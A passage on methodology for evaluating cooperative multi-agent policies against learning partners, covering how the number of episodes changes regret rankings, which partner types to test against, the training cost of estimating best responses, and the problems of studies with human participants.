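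Evaluators have to fix the number of episodes, K, in advance because changing it can reverse the ranking of policies. With the unforgiving partner of the ten-episode game, always defecting has a regret of 9(K − 1) and always cooperating has a regret of 3 for any K, so defecting ranks higher only if the test has a single episode.

The tester also has to specify how each learning partner starts, how it updates and how much it remembers. Given Loftin and Oliehoek's result, the class of all partners who learn is too broad to be informative. A usable set might include a partner who never changes, one who forgives after an episode, one who never forgives and one who uses fictitious play. Unforgiving partners with conflicting conventions will make some regret unavoidable, so the tester should report results for them separately.

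The best response has to maximise the total return over all K episodes. Adding up the best return in each episode would wrongly take the partner's hostility as given, as external regret does. U* therefore takes much more training to estimate. The usual ten million steps would cover only 250 relationships of 100 kitchen episodes each.

Tests with people are also difficult because researchers cannot erase what a participant has learned. When each person plays with several policies in turn, what they learn from one affects how they play with the next. A study of how partnerships develop from the start would need different participants for each policy, and enough of them to tell whether poor results come from the policy or from a difficult participant.
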